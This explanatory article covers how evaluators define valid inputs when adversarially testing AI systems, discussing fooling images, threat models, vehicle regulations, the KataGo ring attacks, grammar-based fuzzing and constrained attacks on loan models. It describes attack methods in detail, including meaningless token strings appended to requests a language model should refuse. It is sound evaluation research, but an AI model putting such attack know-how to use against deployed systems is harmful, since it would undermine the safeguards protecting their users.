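# Defining valid inputs when adversarially testing AI systems

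## What makes a test input valid?

Adversarial testing searches for inputs that make an AI system fail. A person or program changes an input step by step, keeping the changes that make the system do worse. This search can end on an input that no user, attacker or environment would ever produce, so the evaluator needs to specify which inputs count as legitimate tests. An input that meets this specification is a valid input. Evaluators face this problem with image classifiers, driving systems, language models and AI agents, and the robustness they report depends on the specification they choose.

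In an early example, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tested a small neural network that misread fewer than 1% of the test digits in MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale scans of handwritten digits. They started with random noise, repeatedly mutated the pixel values, and kept whichever image the network most confidently labelled as a given digit. In fewer than 50 rounds, every run found images for all ten digits that look like static to a person but that the network labelled with at least 99.99% confidence.

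The test may not have been fair to the classifier. The image shows no digit, and the classifier can only answer with one of the ten digits, so every answer it could give was wrong. The input space, meaning everything the system can technically accept, contains 256 to the power 784 different pixel grids, a number 1,889 digits long, and MNIST contains 70,000 of them.

Most searches stay closer to real data. They start from a seed, a real input whose correct answer the tester already knows, and change it so little that the answer should stay the same. Using a seed helps testers avoid what software engineers call the oracle problem. An oracle is whatever determines the correct output for a test input. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe a perfect oracle, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer, but acknowledge that it is unavailable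 except in trivial cases. Testers without a formal specification or an automatic check have to judge the outputs by hand.

A test input made by changing a seed input keeps the seed's label, which may no longer fit. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) describes one tool whose brightness changes left some images almost entirely white or black, and another that turned a photograph of a 5 from a house number into a convincing 1.

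### Why the system does not reject bad inputs itself

Ordinary software often checks whether its inputs are valid. A square-root function for real numbers, for example, has a precondition that its input is not negative, and it raises an error if that check fails. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) formalize the specification of an ordinary component as a mapping from each input to either a proper output or an error value *e*. The code first tests whether the input is valid, then runs either the working logic or the error handling. They contrast this with a neural network, which typically has no *e* among its outputs and no separate checking stage. The network computes an output for any input of the right shape, so an animal classifier that receives a picture of a car returns the name of an animal.

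Because a neural network has no separate stage for checking inputs, valid and invalid inputs run through the same neurons, and invalid ones can make its tests look more thorough than they are. This doesn't happen in ordinary code, where an invalid input exercises only the checking and error-handling parts, not the working logic. Dola and colleagues found one case in which valid and invalid tests activated almost the same share of the network, a difference of one neuron in 52. On average, 42% of the inputs produced by three published test generators were invalid, as classified by a model that had learned what the training data look like.

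One could try giving the network an extra class for inputs that belong to none of the others. Nguyen and colleagues added an eleventh class, "fooling images", to a digit classifier, filled it with the unrecognisable images their evolutionary search had found, retrained the network and searched again. After 15 repetitions, the search still found unrecognisable images that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. The same remedy worked much better on a network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where median confidence in the evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers suspected that evolved images are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

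*Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* suggests that classifiers give odd images high confidence because they learn only where to draw boundaries between classes. The region on the "3" side of every boundary can extend far beyond actual 3s, and an image deep inside that region gets high confidence however odd it is. A model that also learned how probable each image is could flag the odd ones, but in 2014 such models did not scale to ImageNet. Even if a network rejects inputs well, someone still has to decide what belongs in the reject class.

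### Six senses of "valid"

Testers define validity differently. Dola and colleagues count an input as valid if it fits the distribution of the training data. Riccio and Tonella require it to be "recognisable by human domain experts in the input domain", meaning that a person can confidently assign it a label from that domain. They note in a footnote that realism is a different notion. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) says that validity "extends across multiple dimensions", and the studies it covers check validity in ways that range from measuring pixel distances to looking at the images.

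In practice, "invalid" often covers several different problems. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, worked with a company that looks for faults in photographs of power grids and wanted to add Canadian snow to pictures from South Korea. They reject one snowy picture because the white-out would stop even an expert from seeing a fault, although white-outs do happen. They reject another as unrealistic because its snowflakes make no sense.

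To separate these senses of "valid", suppose a company uses a language model to check travel claims. The model accepts any text, although claims are supposed to be records with fixed fields. The company's only rule is to approve claims under 500 euros and reject the rest. Its archive keeps only complete claims. The seed is an ordinary claim for a 300-euro flight, which the model should approve.

| Sense | Definition | An input that meets it |
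|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | It follows the written rules of its format | Every field holds the permitted type of entry, but the traveller returns before departing and the currency is "QZX" |
| Physically or causally possible | Some process in the world could produce it, along with whatever it depicts | The letters a cat leaves by walking over the keyboard |
| Recognisable | A competent person can confidently give the correct answer | A rhyme asking for 9,000 euros for last week's ride to the Moon |
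| Label-preserving | Its correct answer is the same as the seed's | The seed in cipher, with the return date moved to before the departure |
| Realistic | It resembles the real data that the evaluator has collected | Ordinary wording, layout and prices, but a missing bracket, reversed dates and two totals, one on each side of the limit |
| Likely in use | The deployed system will receive it fairly often | The first few characters of a claim whose upload broke off |

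Each example fails the other five senses, with one unavoidable exception. Any input that arrives in use is possible, so the broken upload is possible too. Enciphering the claim does not change its amount, so the rule still approves it and the label is preserved, whether or not any clerk can read it. Unlike the other senses, label preservation needs a seed input. An input generated from scratch can be recognisable or realistic, but it has no earlier answer to preserve.

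### Where the senses disagree

A photograph of a car, shown to an animal classifier, is well-formed, possible and realistic. If the classifier runs on a roadside wildlife camera, such a photograph is also likely. Riccio and Tonella still count it as invalid because no label in the domain fits it. That rule is reasonable for testing how well the system tells animals apart, but it would be a poor one for testing whether the camera raises false alarms, because cars are among the main inputs such a test should cover.

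Published definitions disagree about whether an unrealistic but recognisable image is a valid test input. Riccio and Tonella count a digitally altered dog as valid, even if it looks extremely unrealistic, as long as people recognise the animal. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, write that cartoon-like images are "arguably not valid test inputs" even when the object is identifiable. They ask human raters separately whether the original label still applies and how realistic the image looks, and they count how often raters could not decide about the label. The disagreement seems to be mostly about where the system will be used. One of their test systems detects objects in road scenes, where cartoon dogs rarely appear, but a website that sorts uploaded pictures receives them daily.

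A realism score also cannot establish whether people can recognise an image. *TestifAI* (2026), which tests systems under several simultaneous distortions, scores images by a statistical distance from undistorted ones. Among images with equal scores, people could identify some but not others.

A meaningless string of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) is harder to classify. It is well-formed, since the model accepts any sequence of tokens, and possible, since anyone can paste it into a chat window. But no reader can make sense of it, and it doesn't resemble an ordinary message. It is very unlikely to come from an ordinary user, but an attacker who has learned that it works will send it on purpose. If the attacker appends it to a request the model should refuse, refusal is still the correct answer, so the input keeps its label.

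The last case is a real accident, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. She was crossing a road at night with a bicycle, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The scene was possible and realistic, and any driver would have known the right response.

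The scene was also improbable by one measure. Ten years of crash records for that stretch showed no injured pedestrian. But a count along about 500 feet of the road found 66 people on foot in a single day. A nearby concert probably raised that number. An evaluator who admits only likely inputs would have to choose between those figures, and one who relied on the crash records would have had reason to leave the scene out. When the failure is fatal, low likelihood is a bad reason to exclude a test, however much likelihood should count when averaging results.

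### Notation

Let *X* be the set of all possible inputs and *V* the subset that is valid. For an input *x*, *f*(*x*) is the system's answer and *c*(*x*) is the correct answer. The valid neighbours of a seed *x* form the set *V*(*x*), which contains *x* itself and every other member of *V* that the evaluator accepts as an altered version of *x*.

- Worst-case robustness over *V* is the share of seeds *x* for which *f*(*x*′) = *c*(*x*′) for every *x*′ in *V*(*x*). One wrong answer anywhere in *V*(*x*) loses the seed.
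- The failure rate under *P* is the probability that *f*(*x*) ≠ *c*(*x*) when *x* comes from *P*, a probability distribution on *V*.

Worst-case robustness and average robustness to random perturbations can rank systems differently. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) imagine two networks that read medical scans from imperfect machines. The first withstands every perturbation on 80% of scans but often fails under random noise on the other 20%. The second withstands 95% of random perturbations overall but withstands every perturbation on far fewer scans. They argue that the second would be better for patients.

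Both measures use *c*(*x*′), the correct answer for the changed input, which testers usually do not have. Wang and colleagues list two common substitutes. One counts a failure when the prediction changes, *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*), and the other when the prediction differs from the seed's label, *f*(*x*′) ≠ *c*(*x*). Suppose a search turns a 5 into a clear 1, and the network, which had read the seed correctly, now answers "1". Both substitutes record a failure even though the network is right. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) points out that comparing predictions gives the same verdict as comparing with the truth if the changed image keeps its label and the system was correct on the original. Both substitutes are therefore reliable only if the change preserves the label.

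Evaluators seldom have a full list of the inputs in *V*, so they use a validator, an automatic check that accepts or rejects each input. A validator can err by accepting an invalid input (a false acceptance) or rejecting a valid one (a false rejection). Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only what is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In these terms, a validator is sound if it makes no false acceptances and complete if it makes no false rejections. Neither property is enough alone, since a validator that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A whole specification can err in the same ways, by including inputs the system will never have to handle or excluding ones it will. For example, test rules copied from the design of the Tempe vehicle would have falsely rejected the pedestrian.

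The two errors distort the measures differently. In an example with two seeds, A and B, each seed has five valid neighbours, including itself. The system answers wrongly on two of A's neighbours and none of B's, and *P* gives every input in *V* the same probability. *V* then shrinks but still contains both seeds.

| Inputs removed from *V* | Worst-case robustness | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 2 seeds | 2 of 10, or 20% |
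| Both of A's failures | 2 of 2 seeds | 0 of 8, or 0% |
| One of A's failures | 1 of 2 seeds | 1 of 9, or 11% |
| Two of B's correct answers | 1 of 2 seeds | 2 of 8, or 25% |

Removing inputs from *V*(*x*) never lowers worst-case robustness in this table, and it cannot do so in general while the seeds stay the same, because a system that answers correctly on all of *V*(*x*) also does so on any part of it. A false rejection can therefore raise measured worst-case robustness but not lower it, while a false acceptance can lower it but not raise it. The failure rate can move in either direction, falling when the removed inputs were failures and rising when they were successes.

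The rule holds for the true worst case, but a real search has a limited budget. It measures robust accuracy, the share of test cases the system still answers correctly after the search has tried to break them. Ghobari and colleagues warn that testing invalid inputs leaves less time for valid ones, so real flaws may go unnoticed. If a loose specification fills *V* with invalid inputs that the system happens to handle well, the search may run out of time before it finds a failure, which raises the reported robust accuracy.

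## Who decides which inputs a system must handle?

An evaluator can choose the set of valid inputs, *V*, only after deciding what they want to learn from the test. To learn whether someone could break the system on purpose, the evaluator should include any input an attacker can send, however odd. To learn whether the system copes with ordinary use and bad luck, the evaluator should include any input that could arise without malice. To check that a product does what its maker promised, the evaluator takes *V* from the written specification.

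These three authorities can disagree about the same input. Suppose a self-driving car approaches a junction where the stop sign lies on the ground. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that an attacker can knock a sign over without knowing any machine learning, and that wind can do the same. The fallen sign therefore belongs in both a test against attackers and a test against accidents. It also belongs in a test against the specification if the maker promised that the car would handle junctions with missing signs. Wind will not produce stickers arranged by an algorithm to fool the car's camera, so those belong in a test against attackers and probably nowhere else.

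### What limits a real attacker

A threat model specifies an attacker's limits, meaning what the attacker knows, wants and can change. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by the inputs they can use and look for a real system that fits each case.

| What the attacker may send | Example |
|---|---|
| A given real input, with changes that nobody could detect | None found |
| A given real input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirate crops a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter, and the viewers don't mind |
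| Anything that seems genuine to a person | A television advert makes a voice assistant buy something while its owner listens |
| Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
| Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The empty case is the one that most research on defences had assumed. Gilmer and colleagues found the same rules in well over fifty papers. The tester draws a seed *x* from the data, and the attacker adds a change *δ* whose size may not exceed a small limit *ε*. In the notation introduced earlier, the valid neighbours are

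*V*(*x*) = {*x* + *δ* : ‖*δ*‖ₚ ≤ *ε*}.

The subscript *p* specifies how to measure the size of *δ*. With *p* = ∞, the size is the largest change to any single pixel. With *p* = 2, it is the straight-line distance between the two images, treating each pixel as a coordinate.

This set is a poor model of what real attackers do. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it, which is a huge change by any of these measures. The set is also a poor model of what people fail to notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it usually counts as a large change.

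Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defence for MNIST digits, which no one had yet broken by changing each pixel by at most 0.3 of its full range. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit legible, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a straight line at a random angle across each image, using no knowledge of the network's internals, and typically needed about six attempts to cause an error.

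If a classifier already gets some ordinary images wrong, an attacker can submit unaltered images until it misclassifies one. Many of the defences in the survey raised the error rate on unaltered images, which makes this attack easier.

### Small changes as a practice problem

The usual reply is that nobody should read the small-change test as a model of crime. Ian Goodfellow, who wrote the critique with four others, had helped introduce the test years earlier as a toy problem that was easy to score. If *ε* is small enough, every changed input keeps its seed's label, and few other tests avoid the oracle problem as easily. In a note to the 2018 paper, Goodfellow adds that such work can be useful basic research even if it becomes relevant to security only later.

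Gilmer and colleagues accept that purpose but question whether solutions to the toy problem carry over to harder ones, as hoped. They say the best solutions train the network directly on the test's own measure and don't seem to protect it against other kinds of change. Scoring has also been difficult, because finding the worst *δ* is computationally intractable in general, so testers report the worst one their search found. Later researchers showed that 18 published defences were weaker than first reported.

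A larger *V*(*x*) can never raise a system's true worst-case robustness. So if its measured robustness is higher against an attacker with more freedom, the search must have missed inputs that make the system fail. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern "hardness inversion" and found several cases of it.

The reply justifies limiting attacks to small changes as a laboratory exercise. It does not support the claim that a defended product is safer, because that depends on which attackers the product faces and how often. In Goodfellow's example, drawn from an earlier comparison of image classifiers, one defended model was worth its extra errors on normal images only if attackers using small changes were present at least 7.1% of the time.

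### Inputs the system should refuse

IEEE 610.12, a 1990 glossary of software terms, defines robustness as the degree to which a system functions correctly in the presence of "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". An evaluator who discards every invalid input would leave out much of what this definition covers.

The conflict is mostly about what counts as a correct answer. When a square-root function is given a negative number, the correct output is an error. In the earlier notation, *c*(*x*) = *e* for inputs outside *V*. These inputs are good for testing whether the system refuses, and the tester knows the right answer in advance, but they are bad for testing whether a classifier can tell a 3 from a 5.

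It therefore makes sense to test complete and broken inputs separately and report a score for each. Suppose a company tests its travel-claims model on 100 complete claims and 900 broken ones, and the correct response to a broken claim is to send it back. A model that sends everything back scores 90% overall. Separate scores of 100% on the broken claims and 0% on the complete ones make it clear that the model is useless.

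The refusal test also needs a stricter pass criterion than software testers often use. *Robustness testing*, an online guide to the field, describes a common method that gives a program many valid and exceptional inputs and passes it if it doesn't crash or hang. This method doesn't need an oracle to determine the correct output, but a neural network that never rejects an input would pass.

Some systems can't simply refuse an input. A web form can reject an invalid claim and wait for a corrected one, but a car at motorway speed that meets something outside its specification still has to control its brakes and steering. The specification therefore has to cover how the car should respond in such cases, as well as which inputs it must handle.

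### How regulations draw the line

Makers of automated vehicles specify an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions they designed the system to drive in, such as road types, speeds and weather. Being unable to drive outside the domain doesn't count as a failure, provided the system detects that it has left the domain and responds safely. Makers may therefore be tempted to exclude conditions the system handles badly.

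UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's input, shows one way to limit that temptation. An explanatory note to a 2020 proposal for the regulation, archived by GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle rules, discusses a list of extra scenarios a vehicle might meet. For each one, the maker must explain either why the system will not need to handle it or what the system will do. Under such a rule, a company testing in Tempe that wanted to exclude pedestrians crossing the road would have had to argue that people do not cross there on foot, which the one-day count of pedestrians would have made hard.

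No list can cover every situation, so the regulation also uses a human driver as a benchmark. The 2021 text, as reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, gives exact figures for some situations. For example, at 60 km/h the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front. In conditions the text does not specify, the system must minimize risks at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. Under this standard, the system isn't required to avoid crashes that no driver could have avoided.

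A benchmark such as a careful driver can outlast a list of scenarios. In June 2022, UN regulators adopted amendments that raised the top speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). Tables written for slow traffic had to be extended, but the comparison with a careful driver still made sense. However, the comparison is vague. A proposed change to the guidance for a newer UN regulation on automated driving keeps the careful driver as a general standard but lets makers explain how they apply it, without presuming that any one approach is better (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). Under this change, two makers could test against different sets of scenarios and both comply.

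The European Union's AI Act covers many kinds of system, so its definitions are more abstract. *Article 3* defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the conditions of use given in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If a provider advertises that a product reads handwritten forms, then reading them is part of the product's intended purpose, whatever the manual recommends. The article defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose that a provider could reasonably expect, given how people behave and how the product interacts with other systems, including other AI systems.

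Once the duties in Article 9 of the EU AI Act take effect, providers of high-risk systems will have to evaluate the risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For a model that approves claims, an employee pasting in a whole email thread would be an easy case of foreseeable misuse. A meaningless string that makes the model approve anything is harder to classify. A provider could plausibly have called such strings unforeseeable before anyone discovered them, but that argument is much weaker once researchers have published them. If this is right, the set of inputs a provider must consider grows over time even when the product stays the same.

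### A disputed win at Go

The authorities openly disagreed about KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. The game ends when both players pass in a row.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. During training it could query KataGo's neural network, but in a game it could only place stones or pass, like any player. They contrast this with another group's attack, which added two chosen moves to the board before KataGo's turn. KataGo's network also takes recent moves as input, and the altered record implied that KataGo had just chosen a bad move itself. This amounts to dictating one of KataGo's moves, and an attacker who could do that could make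 it resign.

The first adversary claimed a small corner and scattered weak stones through the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo evaluated its position as winning and passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and won on points. Trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without looking ahead.

The win depended on the scoring rules. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead, remove them and give KataGo the game. The researchers used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a computer score the board automatically. This version left the stones in place, so KataGo got no points for the area around them. In *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, several Go players called this a technicality. One wrote that KataGo's creator was untroubled,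 because such positions are artificial and a little look-ahead prevents the mistake. The paper's figures partly support this. When KataGo examined eight positions per move, the standard adversary won only 15% of games, although a version that used more computation still won 88%.

One of the researchers replied in the same discussion that KataGo had trained under several sets of rules, including these, and that its network receives the current rules as input. The team had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass early to suit human opponents. A critic who had blamed a mismatch between the training and test rules withdrew the claim after checking the details. Another critic still doubted that KataGo had seen enough such positions in training to learn from them.

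The attack was valid under the written specification because KataGo lost under rules it was configured to follow. But it was a weak test of KataGo's usual work, which is playing and analysing games for people, because people settle the status of dead stones by agreement. The researchers removed the disputed inputs and searched again, which was better than continuing to argue about whether the attack was valid.

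The researchers changed KataGo so that it could not pass while passing might still affect the result. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. A newly trained adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, which made KataGo lose under any scoring system. This adversary won 95.7% of games against the modified KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games against the original KataGo searching ten million positions per move. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help, even after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

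KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022, and it soon learned to beat the original ring attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries. One of them won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network searching 65,536 positions per move, again by capturing a ring. They also tried two other defences, running nine rounds of attack and defence and separately building a Go program on a different type of neural network. New ring attacks beat both defences. By one of their measures, a program is "human robust" if nobody can induce it to make a losing blunder that a human would not make, which resembles the careful driver standard in Regulation 157.

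The weakness seems to have lasted. Ke Jie, a Chinese player with eight world titles, said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", making messy moves that the program follows until it collapses. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke said this can work even when the program starts nine stones ahead. This is a player's description, not a measured win rate, but it matches what the researchers had done. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that a month earlier the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had beaten KataGo by two games to one. Shin had a two-stone head start and apparently won by ordinary good play.

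## How do grammars and feature constraints define valid inputs?

After deciding whose inputs count, an evaluator must describe *V* precisely enough for a computer to check. The most direct way is to write rules. For text, code and file formats, the rules usually form a grammar. For records with fixed fields, such as loan applications, they are feature constraints, which are conditions the fields must satisfy together.

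A context-free grammar is a list of replacement rules. Each rule gives a symbol and whatever may replace it, with a vertical bar between alternatives. These five rules generate every program in a toy language:

- *program* → *line* | *line* ; *program*
- *line* → *declaration* | *use*
- *declaration* → let *name* = 1
- *use* → print *name*
- *name* → a | b

A generator starts from *program* and keeps replacing symbols until only ordinary text remains. One run goes like this:

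1. *program*
2. *line* ; *program*
3. *declaration* ; *program*
4. let *name* = 1 ; *program*
5. let a = 1 ; *program*
6. let a = 1 ; *line*
7. let a = 1 ; *use*
8. let a = 1 ; print *name*
9. let a = 1 ; print b

The same rules can serve as a validator. A parser works backwards from a finished text and rejects it if no series of replacements could have produced it.

The program in the last step is well-formed, but it prints b without declaring it. "Context-free" means that a rule applies the same way wherever its symbol appears, so the choice of the second name cannot depend on the first. With only two possible names, an author could write separate rules for every case, but no context-free grammar can require the names to match when they can be any length. *Fuzzing with Constraints*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book* on automated testing, gives another example, a field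 that must contain the length of a different field. Checksums, which are numbers calculated from the rest of a file to reveal damage, cause the same problem, because a generator that picks the digits freely will almost always get them wrong.

### Constraints on top of a grammar

In *Input Invariants*, Steinhöfel and Zeller (2022) keep the grammar and add a second layer of rules, written in a language called ISLa. The toy language needs only one constraint, which is that every *use* must come after a *declaration* with the same *name*. They report that a few such constraints made 100% of the generated inputs semantically valid, and that the inputs remained diverse.

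ISLa starts with an unfinished derivation, satisfies the constraints, and only then fills in the rest of the text. It passes conditions on lengths and numbers to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas. *Electronic Appendix to "Input Invariants"* (Steinhöfel, 2022) gives the example of a plain-text format in which the line under a title must be at least as long as the title. A checksum needs a short piece of code to calculate the correct value, and this code has to run last, after every field it depends on is final.

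Steinhöfel requires the solver to be sound, meaning it never produces an invalid input, but acknowledges that it is usually incomplete, meaning it misses some valid ones.

A generator that produces only valid inputs can still be useless. *Fuzzing MLIR Compilers with Custom Mutation Synthesis* (2024) describes an attempt to use ISLa on a compiler for neural networks. The grammar covered only 25 operations, yet a graduate student spent several days debugging the constraints. With the constraints on, ISLa generated only programs made of the one operation that does nothing, and the researchers had to turn the constraints off to get the other 24.

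### When a compiler bug is not a bug

The best-known argument for restricting a generator comes from testing compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions. A tester can compile one random program with several compilers, run the results and compare the outputs. If the program has a single correct meaning and the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. This solves the oracle problem, because nobody has to work out the correct output by hand. But the C language leaves the result of some operations, such as dividing by zero, undefined, and a compiler may do anything with a program that performs one. Two compilers can then disagree without either being wrong.

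In *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, a program generator they built to avoid undefined and unspecified behaviour. The 1999 C standard describes 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose between several results. Many of these depend on what happens when the program runs, which a grammar does not describe, so Csmith analyses each program while generating it. In three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

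Developers could not easily dismiss these reports. The blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) points out that they could have done so if a bug had appeared only in dubious code.

Development versions of Csmith generated some programs with undefined behaviour, wrongly treating them as valid, according to Frama-C's *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011). Frama-C, which analyses C code without running it, found these programs, and Csmith's developers fixed the problem. The programs had compiled and run normally, so a validator that only checked whether a program runs would have accepted them.

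Avoiding undefined behaviour can also narrow the tests. If a generator puts a check in front of every risky operation, for example to make sure that a divisor is not zero, it never produces the many valid programs that lack such checks. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen*, by Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, describes a later generator that avoids undefined behaviour without these checks. YARPGen found more than 220 bugs in compilers, including GCC and LLVM, which Csmith had also tested.

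### Grammars as tests of language models

A grammar for English sentences can generate tests for a language model in a similar way. For the travel-claims model, one rule might be *claim* → *person* requests *amount* euros for a *journey*. Replacing "Anna" with "Omar" should not change the decision, but replacing 300 with 700 should. Whoever writes the grammar can mark which choices preserve the label, and any two sentences that differ only in those choices form a test.

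Two tools from around 2020 use grammars to generate test sentences. Ogma, by Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, sends each sentence to two text classifiers that do the same job. When their answers differ sharply, it makes small changes to the sentence's derivation to look for more disagreements nearby. It found thousands of errors in three real-world classifiers. Astraea, by Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, looks for bias by changing details such as a person's gender and checking whether the answer changes. It generated more than 573,000 tests for 18 language systems, and over 102,000 of them revealed a fairness violation.

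These counts depend on the grammar more than Csmith's do. A compiler rejects most malformed programs, so a mistake in the grammar soon becomes obvious. A language model answers a garbled sentence like any other, so the tester may record a mistake in the grammar as a failure of the model. Astraea's results also depend on the assumption that the changed detail should make no difference, which is reasonable for a person's gender in a travel claim but not in every medical question.

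### Rules for tables

Tabular data need a different kind of rule, because the difficulty lies in how the fields fit together. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, defined a small language for such rules. It covers four types of constraint:

- An immutable field must keep the value it has in the seed.
- A bound sets the lowest or highest value of a field.
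- A type makes a field a continuous number, a whole number or one of a fixed list of categories.
- A relation links several fields, often through arithmetic.

The language has its own grammar:

*ω* → *ω*₁ ∧ *ω*₂ | *ω*₁ ∨ *ω*₂ | *ψ*₁ ≽ *ψ*₂ | *f* ∈ {*ψ*₁, …, *ψ*ₖ}

*ψ* → *c* | *f* | *ψ*₁ ⊕ *ψ*₂ | *xᵢ*

Here *ω* is a rule and *ψ* is a numeric expression. An expression can be a constant *c*, a field *f*, the seed's original value *xᵢ*, or two expressions joined by ⊕, which stands for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. A rule can compare two expressions, with ≽ standing for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >. It can also limit a field to a list of values, or join two rules with "and" (∧) or "or" (∨). If Ω is the full set of rules, the valid neighbours of a seed are

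*V*(*x*) = {*x* + *δ* : ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* and *x* + *δ* satisfies Ω}.

This is the small-change test from image research with an extra condition. The team's rules for data from Lending Club, an American loan company, include 94 bounds, 19 immutable fields and 10 relations. One relation links the monthly instalment *I* to the loan *L*, the monthly interest rate *R* and the term *T* in months:

*I* = *L* · *R*(1 + *R*)^*T* / ((1 + *R*)^*T* − 1).

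The rules are not all equally well justified. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes rules for several datasets. In the data on web addresses, a host name logically cannot be longer than the address containing it. In the network data, the 1,500-byte limit on packets comes from how networks operate, while the rule that an attacker cannot reduce the number of connections comes from a threat model. In the loan data, the immutable fields are those that the lender controls, and the bounds are the lowest and highest values in the training set. An applicant who earns one euro more than anyone in the training set would therefore wrongly count as invalid.

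### A search that follows the rules

Suppose someone who earns 2,000 euros a month applies for a loan of 10,000 euros over 36 months at 1% a month. The formula gives an instalment of 332.14 euros, and another field records the instalment as a share of income, 0.166. A model rejects the application, and the search looks for a small change that would get it approved.

An ordinary image attack could lower the instalment to 250 euros and change nothing else, producing a combination that no lender's form would contain. To steer the search away from such combinations, Simonetto and colleagues turn each rule into a penalty that is zero when the application satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the violation.

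| Rule | Penalty | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Income is at most 20,000 | The excess over 20,000, or zero | 0 |
| Term is 36 or 60 months | Distance to the nearer of the two | 0 |
| Instalment matches the formula | Distance from the formula's result | 82.14 |
| Share equals instalment divided by income | Distance from the correct share | 0.041 |

The search adds the penalties when two rules are joined by "and", and takes the smaller penalty when they are joined by "or". It also rescales all fields to the range 0 to 1, because the amounts in euros would otherwise outweigh the share.

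Simonetto and colleagues use these penalties in CAPGD, a search that follows gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the fields increases a score fastest. Each round of CAPGD has five steps:

1. Score the current application as the model's error minus the sum of the penalties.
2. Move the fields a short way along the gradient of that score.
3. If the total change from the seed now exceeds *ε*, pull the application back to the nearest point within the limit. This is the projection.
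4. Blend the move with the previous one, so that the search keeps some momentum, and project again.
5. Repair the application by recalculating every field that a rule sets equal to a formula.

Suppose that after step 4 the income is 2,100 euros, the instalment 320 and the share 0.150. The repair resets the instalment to 332.14 and then the share to 332.14 / 2,100, or 0.158, leaving only the change in income intact. The repair can undo the change that was fooling the model, and because it comes after the projection, it can also push the application back outside *ε*. The complete attack therefore ends with a separate check that the application satisfies every rule, lies within *ε*, and gets an answer different from the seed's label.

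The search begins with large steps of size 2*ε*. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps improved the score or if the best score has stopped rising. It runs once from the seed and once from a random point within *ε*, to avoid getting stuck in a region where every application is invalid. Removing the repair from each round clearly weakened the attack only on the loan data, where several relations are non-linear.

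Checking the rules only at the end works badly. In 2021 experiments by Simonetto and colleagues, a standard image attack called PGD fooled a neural network on 22.2% of loan applications, but none of the altered applications obeyed the rules. The team then used a solver to look for a valid application close to each of PGD's results. It found one for 2.43% of the original applications, and none of these still fooled the network. When the team added penalties for breaking the rules to PGD's gradient search, it produced valid applications that fooled the network in 9.85% of cases. An evolutionary search, which mutates a population of applications and keeps the best, did so in 97.48%.

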